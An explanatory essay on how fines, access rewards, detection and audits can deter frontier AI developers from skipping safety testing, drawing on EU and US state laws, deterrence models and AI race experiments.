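# Penalties and rewards as incentives for AI developers to follow safety and compute rules

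## The rules, the penalties and the rewards now in place

A government can encourage AI companies to follow a rule by penalizing those that break it or rewarding those that comply. Lawmakers have mostly chosen penalties. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws with fines for *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the United States Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law at the start of December 2026. Rewards are scarcer, and most are still proposals.

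### Three months of testing

A hypothetical developer has finished a model, but a rule requires three months of testing before release. A rival will launch a comparable model in a few weeks, and customers who sign up with the rival may not come back. The developer can run the tests and launch second, release now without testing and hope that nobody finds out, or leave the jurisdiction and sell the model somewhere without the rule.

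The developer's *gain from non-compliance* is what it earns by breaking the rule minus what it earns by following it, before any penalty or reward. Here it consists of three months of extra sales, the saved cost of testing and any lasting advantage from launching early. If the gain is positive, a developer that cares only about money will skip the tests unless the government makes it more profitable to run them.

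A penalty reduces the payoff from skipping the tests without changing the payoff from testing. The size of the reduction depends on the *expected penalty*, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that a violator suffers it. If only one violation in ten ends in a fine of $1 million, a developer that knows this will treat the fine as a cost of about $100,000. The chance of suffering a penalty is usually lower than the chance of detection, because a regulator that notices a violation still has to bring a case, win it and collect.

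A reward, by contrast, makes testing worth more to the developer. Governments can offer cash or *access rewards*, which are benefits other than money (chips, permits, public contracts, faster approval or legal protection). The reward has to depend on the tests, because a permit that the developer would get anyway doesn't affect its decision to test, however valuable the permit is.

Suppose a developer already holds a public contract and expects it to be renewed, and the government announces that it will renew contracts only for companies that test. Skipping the tests now costs the developer the value of the contract, and the developer will weigh that loss as it would a fine of the same size and likelihood. Withdrawing an expected reward therefore works like a penalty. Offering a new contract of the same value to companies that test would create an equally strong incentive, but it would leave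 a compliant developer better off than before, while the threat to an existing contract only leaves a violator worse off.

Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 made US states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order doesn't fine states, but a state that had budgeted for the money is left with a shortfall.

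A developer's ability to leave the market limits what penalties can achieve. Its *reservation value* is the best payoff it can expect without complying, after expected penalties, whether it breaks the rule or leaves the market. Compliance must be worth at least this much. A bigger fine lowers the payoff from skipping the tests but not the payoff from selling elsewhere, so once leaving is better than skipping the tests, raising the fine further gives the developer no more reason to stay and test.

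At the panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult, though he was mainly worried about smaller businesses. A frontier developer could not avoid the state laws just by moving its office. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, so the developer would have to block users in those states.

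A sanction can also hurt the government that imposes it. If government agencies run their cyber defence on a developer's models, for example, banning those models hurts the agencies too. *Strategic leverage* is a developer's power to make a sanction harmful to the government in this way. It lowers the expected penalty by giving the developer reason to doubt that the government will go through with it, but it doesn't increase the gain from an early launch.

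### What the law provides

California was the first state to act, when Governor Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the law requires developers to publish how they govern their models and assess catastrophic risk, and to report certain incidents. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). It was $10 million in an earlier version, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

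New York made the same cut to its penalties. Governor Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendment cut both maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The New York Law Journal (2025) summarised the remaining duties as publishing safety protocols and reporting incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred.

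Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act combines New York's penalty scale with California's whistleblower protections, which New York had left out (DLA Piper, 2026). It also adds a duty to retain an independent third party for a yearly audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) highlight in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The act takes effect in stages, which Latham & Watkins and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) both set out.

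In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties, and its Article 101 sets the fines for providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 101* reproduces the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* describes what providers must do.

The last row of the table is a bill led by Senator Mark Warner, with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The bill's penalty figure comes from Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026).

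| Measure | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of training content; for the most advanced models, also address risks of large-scale harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission, through its AI Office | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European Commission; Help Net Security; Mills |
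| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General | 1 January 2026 | Morrison Foerster; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State Attorney General | 1 January 2027 | Morrison Foerster; New York Law Journal |
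| Illinois SB 315 | Publish and follow a safety framework, disclose to the state, protect whistleblowers, retain an outside auditor every year | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State Attorney General | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Latham & Watkins; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Schatz–Warner): **bill, not law** | Meet standards from a new AI Safety Board | $250,000 per violation per day, according to press coverage | The proposed board, inside the Department of Commerce | None; introduced 24 September 2026 | Mills |

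The maximum penalty rises with a company's turnover in Europe but is fixed in the three American states. All three states put their heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For the smallest company in that group, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the share shrinks as revenue grows. The European maximum is €15 million until turnover passes €500 million and 3% of turnover above that, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The New York Law Journal called the stakes in New York "modest", which seems fair. The state maximums apply per violation, though, so a developer with several violations could owe several times the figure in the table.

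These are maximums, and the expected penalty also depends on how likely a developer is to be penalized. Before fining a provider under Article 101, the Commission must hear the provider and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In the states, penalties depend on whether the Attorney General decides to sue. Some of the duties make violations easier to detect. An Illinois auditor may find violations that a regulator would miss, and so may an employee who can safely speak up. Wilson Sonsini notes that California also lets covered employees bring their own lawsuits over retaliation. In Europe, companies that build on a developer's model can complain to the AI Office, according to Mondaq.

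Mondaq also reports that the AI Office can restrict a model's availability in the EU in serious cases. This may worry a developer more than the fine, because it would lose its European sales of that model for as long as the restriction lasted. The office has not used this power; its first formal step, in late August 2026, was to send binding requests for information.

The Schatz–Warner bill would impose its penalty by the day, unlike any of the headline fines in force. A flat fine costs the invented developer the same whether it releases one day early or three months early. At $250,000 a day, a violation that lasted the full ninety days would cost up to $22.5 million. A New York bill of November 2026, which its backers call RAISE Act 2.0, would impose up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily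 Fines for AI Safety Violations*. A first violation lasting ninety days would therefore cost up to $90 million. The federal AI Kill Switch Act, another bill, would charge up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

Federal bills from 2026 lapse when the new Congress sits in January 2027 unless they pass first, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. The most relevant to the table is the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).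 As introduced, it would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the bill. If Congress passes that version, it would add to the state penalties rather than replace them.

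### Rewards beside the penalties

Europe's penalty clause includes a small reward, because the Commission must take into account the commitments a provider made under a code of practice when it sets a fine. California's law, SB 53, provides for a public computing cluster, and an analysis by the California Legislature describes a consortium to plan it. SB 53 does not offer the cluster as a reward for compliance, so the cluster has no effect on the decision about the tests, although access to computing power might motivate a developer.

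A draft amendment that reached the House Rules Committee (2026) in June addresses the invented developer's problem much more directly. The developer wants to skip the tests because its rival won't wait. Both companies could keep their places by agreeing to hold back for three months, but such an agreement between competitors invites an antitrust case. The amendment would exempt companies that coordinate a delay exclusively to reduce AI security risks, if they first notify the Attorney General in writing. This legal protection is an access reward. It would cost the Treasury very little, though it would not force a rival to agree. It would also directly reduce the gain from non-compliance, because an early launch is worth most when the rival is about to launch too.

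Senator Warner has also introduced a bill that would make tax benefits for data centres depend on efficiency and sustainability standards, according to Crowell & Moring. The same structure would suit a safety reward, but the bill's standards concern energy and the environment. These measures do not yet amount to a developed system of rewards for safe conduct.

### Safety rules, compute rules and pledges

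Every measure in the table is a *safety rule*, which governs how developers handle the risks of their models through testing, publishing, reporting or allowing audits. A *compute rule* governs the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. It may require them to report large training runs or obtain a licence, or it may cap the computing power they use.

Safety rules and compute rules are easy to confuse, because many safety rules use computing power to define whom they cover. New York's RAISE Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. A developer needs no permission to cross that threshold, but doing so triggers the Act's safety duties. A compute rule might instead require a licence to cross the threshold, or forbid crossing it. The main American compute rules in force are the limits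 on chip exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties wanted to tighten these limits in the year-end defence bill.

A *voluntary pledge* can cover the same subjects as either kind of rule but carries no penalty. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month, and it has no legal force. A company that broke it might lose goodwill in Washington, and perhaps contracts, but would owe no fine. Two weeks earlier Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups had written to Senate leaders that the companies' existing commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory standards and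 independent audits. The letter is advocacy, but its narrow point about enforcement is hard to dispute.

Some pledges later become legally binding. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework commits a violation, Morrison Foerster notes. No law in force sets a fixed testing period, so the invented developer's three-month rule could bind it in California only if the rule were in its framework. If the framework promised three months of tests and the developer released the model after one, it would risk a penalty of up to $1 million. This gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less. If its framework promised only "appropriate" testing, with no number of months, the Attorney General would have a much harder case to bring.

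## Estimating what breaking a rule is worth to a developer

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion has to test its finished model for three months before launch. The tests would cost it $50 million, and the delay would cost it another $950 million in profit. Its gain from non-compliance, D, is therefore $1 billion. A government that wants the tests done has to offset this gain with penalties, rewards or both, without driving the developer out of the market.

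### Comparing the three choices

The developer can comply, break the rule or leave. Let C be its profit from complying, before any penalty or reward. Breaking the rule earns it C + D, by the definition of D. Leaving earns it L, the best payoff it can find elsewhere.

The estimate can also include a penalty F and a reward R, neither of which works perfectly. A violator suffers the penalty with probability p. A compliant developer suffers it by mistake with probability e, perhaps because an inspector misreads a test record. Every compliant developer gets the reward, but so do some uncaught violators. A violator misses the reward with probability v.

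| Choice | Expected payoff | Effect of $1 more penalty | Effect of $1 more reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | C + R − eF | Falls by e | Rises by 1 |
| Break the rule | C + D − pF + (1 − v)R | Falls by p | Rises by 1 − v |
| Leave | L | None | None |

Complying is at least as good as breaking the rule when

C + R − eF ≥ C + D − pF + (1 − v)R

C appears on both sides and drops out. Collecting the penalty and reward terms on the left gives

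(p − e)F + vR ≥ D

Complying is at least as good as leaving when

C + R − eF ≥ L

This second inequality is the *participation condition*. A regulator can check the first inequality without knowing how profitable the developer is overall, because C has dropped out, but it must also know C and L to check the second.

If violators pay the fine half the time (p = 0.5) and compliant developers pay it one time in ten (e = 0.1), p − e is 0.4, and a $1 billion fine offsets only $400 million of D. If compliant developers paid as often as violators, a fine of any size would be useless, because running the tests would not make a developer less likely to pay it. Similarly, if half of all violators collect the reward anyway, only half of its value offsets D.

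A larger penalty can push a developer to leave, because it doesn't change the payoff from leaving, while a compliant developer that stays still runs the risk e of being penalized by mistake. A reward makes complying more attractive relative to both cheating and leaving. If some violators also get the reward, it works better against leaving than against cheating. For example, if the reward is $400 million and half of violators get it, it offsets only $200 million of D, but it adds the full $400 million to the advantage of complying over leaving, since a developer that has left gets none of it.

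Both inequalities assume that the developer cares only about expected money. A developer that feared a ruinous fine would be deterred by a smaller penalty than the first inequality requires.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a simpler version of the first inequality, for companies under India's data-protection law. A company that breaks the law saves the yearly cost of complying but risks a penalty and a loss of reputation. In the worked example, complying costs 100 million rupees, the penalty is 2.5 billion and the loss of reputation another 1 billion. With a 15% chance of suffering both, breaking the law costs 525 million rupees on average, so the company complies. It would comply at any chance above about 3%, which is why the book treats detection, not the size of the penalty, as the weak point.

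That conclusion depends on compliance costing only 4% of the penalty. An official who copied the method for the invented developer might enter the $50 million testing bill as the cost of complying and leave out the delay, which would make the estimate of D 20 times too small. The Indian example does include the damage to a violator's reputation, which is easy to forget. A regulator can subtract the expected damage from D or add it to the penalty, but shouldn't do both.

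### Estimating D from outside

The cost of testing is easy to estimate because an outsider can price the staff, computing power and auditor's fees. An error of 50% in that estimate would change D by only $25 million. The cost of delay makes up 95% of D and is much harder to estimate.

To estimate D, an outsider would need to know how much the new model would add to sales in those three months, how many of those sales would still happen later, and how much of each lost sale would have been profit. Suppose the model would bring the invented developer $2.5 billion in extra sales. If $600 million of that would come later anyway, the developer loses $1.9 billion in sales. If half of that would have been profit, D is $950 million. An outsider who guessed $3.5 billion for the extra sales and got everything else right would put D at $1.45 billion.

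A hypothetical developer with revenue of $40 billion a year is realistic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in autumn 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares publicly. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter, up from $11.56 billion in the second. Over nine months, the company took in $33.24 billion.

If Anthropic's sales had not grown in that quarter, its revenue would have been $5.4 billion lower. That figure is probably higher than the cost of delaying a single model, because some of the growth must have come from models already on sale. Still, a delay of a few months can cost a company growing this quickly a great deal of revenue.

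The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in all of 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Subtracting second-quarter revenue from the half-year total leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter. Third-quarter revenue was about 3.6 times that, even though growth had slowed by then (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A regulator's estimate of D based on the spring accounts could have been far too low by the autumn.

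Profit figures are more likely to mislead, because many of a developer's costs don't fall when a launch is delayed. By launch day, for example, the developer has already paid to train the model. Financial Express reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Multiplying lost sales by the third-quarter margin, which is negative, would wrongly suggest that a delay saves the company money. The net loss of $104 billion over nine months is also a poor guide, because most of it came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and derivatives.

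Compute spending helps estimate how much profit a developer loses when it loses sales. Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. If a developer has to pay for computing power whether or not it has a new model to sell, and the machines stand idle while tests delay the release, almost every dollar of lost sales is a dollar of lost profit. If it can use the machines to train its next model instead, the delay costs less. An outsider who sees only the total commitment can't tell which would happen.

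An outsider can also look for clues in launch timing by comparing a developer's sales before and after its own past launches and a rival's launches. Quarterly totals are too coarse for this, though, because one quarter may contain several launches and price changes.

The developer has much better information, including its sales by model and by week, the contracts that depend on the new release, and what it could do with spare computing power. But it has reason to overstate D if it expects compensation for the delay, or to understate D if it expects a fine scaled to it. A regulator should therefore prefer figures that the company produced for some other purpose, such as the sales forecasts it used to plan its purchases of computing power.

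Customers can lower D as well. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on a provider's AI and bear some of the cost when it proves unsafe. They will pay more for safer AI, so the provider recovers part of what it spends on safety. Competition among these companies generally increases spending on safety. The paper assumes that the companies are all alike, and it doesn't give a figure that a regulator could subtract from the $1 billion. But its result is a reason to check whether customers would pay extra for a tested model before counting the whole testing bill as a loss.

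### How a rival changes D

The $950 million estimate assumes that the rival launches while the developer is still testing. If the rival waits too, the developer loses fewer customers by testing, but it could gain more by cheating, because it would have the market to itself. The size of that extra gain depends on how fast the rival can respond. A rival with a finished model could launch within days, so the head start would be worth little.

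Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in this kind of contest in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 in their main regressions. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant's company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half.

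Playing Unsafe also earned more immediately than playing Safe. It earned 2.4 units instead of 1 against a rival who played Safe, and 2 units instead of 0.6 against a rival who played Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Choosing Unsafe carried a risk that worked much like an expected penalty. A player who won or tied could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this equalled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a player who always chose Unsafe had a 60% chance of losing everything after a win.

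| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Average rate of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting the data, the researchers registered a prediction that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but people did not. The researchers also predicted that people's appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how often they played Unsafe, but found no significant effect.

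The 10% group was added later. Its higher rate of Unsafe play is statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not in the regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk. The groups differed considerably, with 69% of participants in the 10% group coming from South Africa, against 23% in the 60% group. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a larger risk makes people more careful.

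The rules of the game suggest one reason why the larger risk had so little effect. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, against a rival who always plays Safe, playing Safe throughout earns 9 units and half the prize, or 59 units in total. Playing Unsafe once earns 10.4 units and the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, the chance of losing everything is then only 10%, so this choice is worth about 99 units on average. The risk grew with the amount of Unsafe play, but one Unsafe step was enough to win. A daily fine could have the same weakness if a developer can win the customers by launching a few days early.

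The rival's last move predicted behaviour better than the size of the risk did. Participants who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe. The immediate gain from Unsafe was 1.4 units whatever the rival did, so participants weren't responding to a change in that round's payoff. They may have worried about losing the prize or just been retaliating.

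This result came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their registered predictions had failed. In the type of regression they had registered, which gives each pair of players its own baseline, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is even weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, participants who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe next, but this effect is barely significant in one regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a participant's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect is the opposite, and players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

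The participants were playing for a few pounds, not making decisions on a company's board, so nobody should use these rates to calculate D for a real developer. But the experiment gives some support to the idea that people respond to what a rival has just done, an effect that a regulator would miss if it estimated D for each developer separately.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) put language models in the same game. If language models played as people do, a regulator could cheaply simulate how developers would react to a rule. The results are discouraging. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

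GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but its choices followed a different pattern. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice, and the rival's previous move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano.

The researchers also added a sentence to the instructions that described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by between 50.5 and 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16.2% of the time in races with three players, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five.

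When quizzed on the game, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97.4% of the questions about the rules, but only 22.2% of those about how a move changes the state of the race and 16.7% of those about expected payoffs. It wasn't one of the seven models, so this doesn't show that those models made the same mistakes. Still, a regulator that simulated developers this way would mostly learn about the model and the wording it had chosen.

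### When companies slow down by themselves

In the experiment, only a winning or tied player could suffer the setback, but a disaster involving one company's AI could also ruin its competitors, for example if governments shut down the whole industry. Each company would then have a selfish reason to want everyone, including itself, to slow down.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

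In the model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a complete stop) to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

If both firms *race*, they develop at full speed. If they *pace*, the leader waits for the other firm to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety research does. The firms may not start pacing if they are already too far ahead of safety research, because they would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up.

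A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's improves, with α larger than β. If both firms slow from full speed (1) to the speed of safety research (g), each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing at full speed. The firms compare these costs with the *effective hazard*, the danger of racing expressed as a single constant rate of disaster.

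| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; permanent pacing cannot last |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; racing cannot last |

"Settle into" here means reach an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which neither firm could gain by changing course alone. In the middle row, both firms would be better off if both were pacing, but a firm that slows down alone may lose its lead and gain nothing.

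Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so either outcome is possible. If the rival races whatever happens, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit by racing too, and 0.3396 by first slowing down until the rival catches up. The difference is only about 1.5%, so in a case like this a small penalty or reward might be enough to change the firm's choice.

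Pacing becomes easier to sustain when safety research moves faster, when the danger is greater, and when firms care more about future profits. Public funding for safety research might therefore help but may not be enough. If the danger grows steadily from zero as AI pulls ahead of safety research, racing can remain an equilibrium even when the research moves almost as fast as AI.

The hypothetical developer's D of $1 billion leaves out any loss from a disaster. Suppose its future profits are worth $100 billion and skipping the tests adds one percentage point to the chance of losing them all. The expected loss is then $1 billion, which reduces D to zero. If the developer thinks the added risk is only a tenth of a percentage point, D is still $900 million. The developer will act on its own estimate of the risk, even though the regulator may be convinced that the risk is higher.

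The main reason for caution about the model's more hopeful results is that it assumes only two firms, which agree on how dangerous racing is and know exactly where safety research stands. In reality there are more than two developers, and they disagree about both. A single developer that thinks the risk is low could keep racing, which would put the others at a disadvantage if they slowed down.

Secrecy makes pacing harder too. In another version of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a new system. A firm that speeds up in secret can build a lead before its rival responds, and the lead can grow larger the longer the delay before the rival finds out. When the danger is in the middle range, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it by reporting progress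 before deployment. In the testing example, an evaluator who warned the rival of an early launch would give it time to prepare its own launch, which would reduce what the developer could gain by skipping the tests.

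## Setting a penalty that deters

A penalty will deter the hypothetical developer from skipping its tests only if it offsets the $1 billion the developer would gain. Whoever designs the penalty has to decide how the regulator will find violations, how much a violator will lose, and what form the loss will take. A regulator that rarely catches violators needs a much larger penalty than one that usually does.

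### Probability times size

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968), the standard analysis of this trade-off, treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. People offend if they expect to gain more from it, after allowing for possible punishment, than from spending their time and money on something else. An offender who cares only about average gains and losses responds only to the expected penalty, so doubling a fine deters exactly as much as doubling the chance of paying it.

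The European maximum fine of 3% of turnover is $1.2 billion for a developer with a turnover of $40 billion. This is more than the $1 billion the developer would gain by skipping the tests. But if only one violation in five leads to the fine, the expected penalty is $240 million, and the developer still has an expected gain of $760 million from skipping them. Running the tests is the better financial choice only if the chance of being fined is above about 83%.

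Even that assumes the regulator always imposes the maximum fine. If the usual fine were half that, or $600 million, the developer would gain $400 million by skipping the tests even if it were certain to be fined.

Mistaken penalties weaken the deterrent further. If 5% of compliant developers are fined, the deterrent falls from $240 million to $180 million. For the fine to deter violations, the chance of penalizing a real violator would have to reach 88%.

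The American state laws cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million. Even if the developer were sure to pay it, that fine would offset only a thousandth of the $1 billion gain, so no detection rate would be high enough to deter the violation. The state would have to prove 1,000 separate violations for the fines to reach $1 billion, and one skipped round of tests is unlikely to produce that many. A daily fine over the ninety days would have to be about $11 million if the developer were sure to pay it, and about $56 million if the chance of paying were 20%.

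Catching offenders takes police, investigators and courts, while raising a fine costs the government almost nothing. Becker's analysis therefore implies that if offenders care only about the average penalty, the government can save money without losing deterrence by catching fewer of them and fining each one more. In the extreme case, the cheapest policy would be a very large fine that almost nobody pays.

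The argument is weaker when some of the people fined are innocent. In a later lecture, Becker said that the state should also consider how likely it is to punish innocent people. The penalty scheme in each row of the table would deter the invented developer, but the schemes differ in how much a developer that runs all its tests should expect to lose to mistaken penalties.

| Approach | Chance that a violator pays | Chance that a compliant developer pays | Fine needed | Expected cost to a compliant developer |
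|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the fine only | 20% | 5% | $6.7 billion | $333 million |
| Raise the fine and detect more | 50% | 5% | $2.2 billion | $111 million |
| Keep the fine at 3% of turnover and detect far more | 88% | 5% | $1.2 billion | $60 million |
| Raise the fine and make fewer mistakes | 20% | 1% | $5.3 billion | $53 million |

The cost in the last column could drive away a developer willing to comply. Spending money on better investigations would avoid most of that cost.

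Becker shows that people who enjoy risk respond more to the probability of punishment, while people who dislike it respond more to the size of the penalty. He cites studies of seven serious crimes in American states, in which the probability usually had the larger effect. But studies of crimes like burglary and car theft are weak evidence of how company boards behave. A board might be more cautious than a burglar, or less cautious if it has already staked the company on being first.

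### Finding the violation

An *information request* is the cheapest way to check on the developer. The regulator orders the developer to hand over test logs, internal approvals and records of the computing power it used. The weakness is that the developer prepares the answer. Lying is riskier for the developer if the regulator can compare the answer with records the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud company's bills.

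In an *audit*, an outside specialist examines the records or repeats some of the tests. But a yearly audit, like the one Illinois will require, could take place months after launch, when the developer has already won the customers it wanted.

Whistleblowers may know before a launch that a company is skipping its tests. The EU's AI Office now lets people with inside knowledge report anonymously through a secure inbox, where they can also answer follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The public has fewer options, because the office's general complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. Businesses that build on those models have a separate channel, but they must identify themselves, which a business that depends on the developer may hesitate to do.

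*Embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company, could notice in the first week that nobody had started the tests, giving the regulator time to act before release. None of the other methods reliably works this early.

A regulator can combine these methods. Suppose audits uncover half of all violations, whistleblowers 30% and information requests 20%, and that each works independently. Then 28% of violations would escape all three (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8), so the regulator would detect 72%. In practice the detection rate would probably be lower, because a developer that hides a violation well from its auditor may also hide it from most of its staff.

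Detection also doesn't guarantee a penalty. If the regulator wins the full fine in 60% of the cases it detects, the overall chance of a full fine is 43% and the expected penalty is about $518 million. Even with perfect detection, the expected penalty would be only $720 million. At that point, the regulator might deter more violations by hiring better lawyers than by hiring more investigators.

### Who pays the auditor

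An audit raises the chance of a penalty only if the auditor reports what it finds. An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits may lose its next contract if it reports honestly.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Factories that reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

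The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. A random 240 of them went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator changed the arrangement in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
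- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched those of the engineers. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked factories that had hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% of their reports showing particle levels between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

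The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest auditors. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

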